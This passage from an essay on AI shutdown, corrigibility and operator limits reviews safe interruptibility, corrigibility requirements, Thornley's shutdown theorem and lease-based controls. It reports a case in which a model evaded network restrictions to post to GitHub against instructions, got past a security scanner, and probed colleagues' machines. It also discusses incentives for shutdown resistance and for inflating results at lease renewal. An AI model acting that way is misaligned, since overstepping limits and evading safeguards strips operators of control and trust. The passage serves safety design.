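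An agent that also valued the customers' work could take the interruption as a sign that the chips were worth more elsewhere. In a related approach, *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models an agent that aims only to satisfy a human's preferences and receives them from the human together with a shutdown instruction. In practice, developers would have to train an agent to care about the whole cluster while it works on one task, and the game doesn't show how to do that.

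### Training an agent to accept a stop

Interrupting an agent during training can teach it to avoid interruptions. Suppose an agent can run a large experiment worth 10 points or a small one worth 7. If the operator stops half of the large experiments, and the stopped ones score zero, the large experiments average 5 points. The agent therefore learns to choose the small ones, or to hide the large ones from the operator.

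In 2016, Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong proposed a remedy called safe interruptibility, which treats an interruption as a temporary change in the agent's behavior instead of as part of the world it is learning about. Off-policy methods can learn the value of the best actions even when interruptions force the agent to take others. An agent trained this way would still value the large experiment at 10 points and would not learn to avoid the operator. The result requires limits on how often interruptions happen, because if the operator stopped every large experiment, the agent would never discover what one was worth.

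This protects the learning process, but an agent that already understands its off switch could still plan ways to avoid being switched off. It also doesn't apply automatically to RL runs that update a model from the scores of its own attempts. A developer could leave interrupted attempts out of the update so that the model isn't penalised for being stopped, but if the operator stopped an attempt because the agent was misbehaving, the model would learn nothing from the misbehaviour. Penalising the misbehaviour and ignoring the stop seems better, provided the developer can separate the two.

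Nate Soares and colleagues set a broader aim in 2015, which they called corrigibility. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, lists their four requirements. A corrigible agent:

- tolerates or helps with its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off;
- doesn't try to manipulate or deceive them;
- tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, if they break;
- preserves the programmers' ability to correct it or shut it down as the system changes.

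One approach is to compensate the agent for being stopped. Suppose finishing its work is worth 10 to the agent. If being stopped is worth 8, the agent would give up as much as 2 to prevent it. If being stopped is worth 12, the agent gains by getting itself stopped. Setting the compensation at exactly 10 removes both incentives, but the agent then has no reason to repair a broken switch, which it must do to meet the third requirement. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, this kind of indifference was the best result that Soares and colleagues found.

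The philosopher Elliott Thornley generalized the difficulty in 2024. He proved that, under six assumptions, an agent that prefers the likely results of staying on will try to prevent a shutdown, and one that prefers the results of being shut down will try to cause it. One assumption is that the agent cares only about the consequences of tampering with its shutdown button, not the tampering itself.

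Thornley proposes building agents that have preferences only between runs of the same length. Such an agent prefers a productive two-hour run to an unproductive two-hour run, but has no preference between a two-hour run and a five-hour one. It therefore has no reason to spend effort making its run longer or shorter.

Thorstad says Carissa Cullen, Thornley and colleagues tested this in 2026 with agents that collected coins on a small grid and could press a button to extend the game. The training reward encouraged agents to vary the length of their games. The researchers measured neutrality between lengths by entropy, which is 1 bit if an agent chooses two lengths equally often, about 0.47 bits if it chooses one 90% of the time, and zero if it always chooses the same one. They measured usefulness by comparing the coins an agent collected with the most it could have collected in a game of that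 length. The trained agents came close to the maximum on both measures.

Thorstad objects that making an agent neutral between shorter and longer runs gives up too much performance. Suppose an agent could complete 10 experiments in two hours or 40 in five. An ordinary agent would choose the longer run, while a neutral one would choose each half the time and average 25 experiments. If the longer run produced 400 experiments, the neutral agent would still choose it only half the time. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure of usefulness differs from the everyday meaning of the word.

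On a shared cluster the loss could be much smaller, because the operator usually decides how long a job runs. An agent that doesn't try to influence that decision suits a scheduler well. But success at collecting coins on a grid is weak evidence that the method would work for an agent running a laboratory's experiments.

Thorstad also doubts that the original problem is as hard as Thornley's theorem suggests. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An agent that cares about people's wishes could likewise prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. After such a request, it would object to tampering with the button, so the theorem would no longer apply.

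Thornley argues that it would be hard to train agents that always do what people want, or that reliably avoid tampering. Thorstad answers that an agent can be less than perfectly obedient and still heed an urgent warning. That seems right for warnings of catastrophe, but it is less reassuring for an operator who wants an agent to stop for a routine reason.

Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, found that seven models mostly complied with requests to stop, but that none complied every time.

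### A model that kept trying

The long-running model that OpenAI temporarily withdrew from internal use provides some evidence from outside these theories. The model had disproved a conjecture in geometry. According to the company's July 2026 account, it often kept trying when it ran into a restriction, whereas earlier models would stop and return to the user.

In one case, OpenAI had the model attempt a public benchmark for training a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI told it to post its results only to the company's Slack, but the benchmark's instructions asked entrants to submit theirs publicly on GitHub. The model spent an hour finding a flaw in the restrictions meant to block outside access, then submitted its results to GitHub. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other entrants had already seen the method,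 and several used it in record-breaking entries.

In another case, the model tried to obtain other systems' private solutions to a problem. When a security scanner blocked its first attempt, the model got past the scanner while telling the user what it was doing. Knowing about the restriction therefore wasn't enough to make the model comply.

Two smaller incidents are more worrying for scheduling than OpenAI's "low-severity" rating suggests. The new safeguards missed both when OpenAI replayed earlier tasks. In one, the model noticed that a computing resource had disappeared and began exploring other machines without good reason, including some belonging to other employees, which it failed to enter. In the other, its commands were hanging, so it tried to end every process it had permission to end on its machine, but the command timed out before it ran. An ordinary job usually just fails when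 it loses a machine or gets stuck, whereas the model tried to act on other machines and processes.

These cases fit a mild version of the argument about goals, in which an agent treats a restriction as an obstacle to finishing its task. They don't show a model that wants compute for its own sake or fears being switched off. The benchmark task had a clear end, and the model had received conflicting instructions. Earlier models may have lacked the skill to find the flaw, so greater persistence might explain only part of the difference. OpenAI found that the model behaved better over long sessions after it was trained to remember its instructions, which suggests that it broke some rules because it had forgotten them.

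### Leases, end conditions and limits outside the agent

An operator can limit an agent without first determining its goals. A lease that expires unless somebody with authority renews it has an advantage over a stop command, which an agent can block to gain time. Blocking messages doesn't prolong a job that ends by default. Ye and Tan's contracts include a fixed duration but no renewal procedure. An action that has already started can exceed that duration, just as it can exceed their token budgets.

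Leases also give the scheduler a finite job. Suppose the operator grants the research agent 512 chip-hours at a time, with a ceiling of 64 chips. Each grant takes at least eight hours, so the scheduler can estimate how much time is left on it. If the agent waits four hours for its chips, the grant takes 12 hours, 1.5 times as long as it would have without the wait.

The comparison has to account for the ceiling. The same work would take only about two hours on a private quarter of the cluster, and a scheduler that used this figure would try to compensate for the ceiling, as Duru would for a throttle.

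The right length for a lease depends on how much time the operator's staff have for reviews. With eight-hour leases, an agent that goes wrong at a random moment has an average of four hours left. One-hour leases reduce this to 30 minutes, but need 24 renewals a day instead of three. If a laboratory runs 100 agents and each review takes ten minutes, eight-hour leases require 50 hours of staff time a day and one-hour leases require 400. Reviewers would also be unlikely to read all 2,400 daily requests carefully. A sensible compromise is for software to renew short leases while its checks pass, and for a person to review each agent once a day.

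An agent that wants to continue has a reason to make its results look more promising than they are when its lease is up for renewal, so the reviewer needs measurements that the agent can't edit. Like a budget, the lease also has to cover every job that the agent has started. To avoid cutting the agent off halfway through a payment, the operator could block new outside actions for the last few minutes of each lease.

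An agent has less reason to seek a renewal if its task has a defined end. For example, the operator could ask for the best result from 200 experiments, using no more than 512 chip-hours, instead of asking the agent to find better ways to train models. Ye and Tan give each condition for success a weight, and the task succeeds when the total weight of the conditions met reaches a chosen threshold. The task also ends if the time or budget runs out, somebody cancels it, or an error makes it impossible to continue. In a test with urgent communication tasks, one of their agents without these limits kept evaluating its work and never submitted anything, while the version with limits completed the task.

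The operator has to specify carefully when a task ends. An agent that must be certain of its answer can always check it again, and going from 99% to 99.9% certainty may take more compute than the original task. A limit on effort prevents this. The task also needs an acceptable way to fail. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face had tasks with a clear end that they could not reach. If an honest "I couldn't do this" scores better than cheating, an agent has less reason to look for a way around the rules.

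Tight time limits cut off some work that would have succeeded. Ye and Tan gave a model 50 logic puzzles under different settings. With 30 seconds and no extended reasoning, it solved 70% of them and ran out of time on 26%. With 90 seconds and a moderate amount of reasoning, it solved 86% and ran out of time on 10%. Both the time limit and the amount of reasoning changed, so the difference can't be attributed to the deadline alone.

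None of this helps if an agent can extend its own lease or rewrite its end condition. The operator has to keep leases, quotas and budgets on systems the agent can't change, as OpenAI does with permissions in Control Room. This becomes harder as agents write more of a laboratory's software. Someone who doesn't depend on the agent's results should approve any change it makes to the scheduler, the monitor or the renewal service, because even a well-behaved agent could introduce a bug that lets it keep running.

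Whether an agent can alter a limit also depends on which model it runs. OpenAI's restrictions on outside access held against models that gave up, then failed against one that worked on them for an hour. A test with a less persistent model or a much shorter session would have missed the failure. Operators should test their limits with the most persistent model they intend to run, for as long as its real sessions will last. They can't spend a month testing every agent that might run for a month, so they should start such agents on short leases, which they can lengthen as they see how the agents behave.
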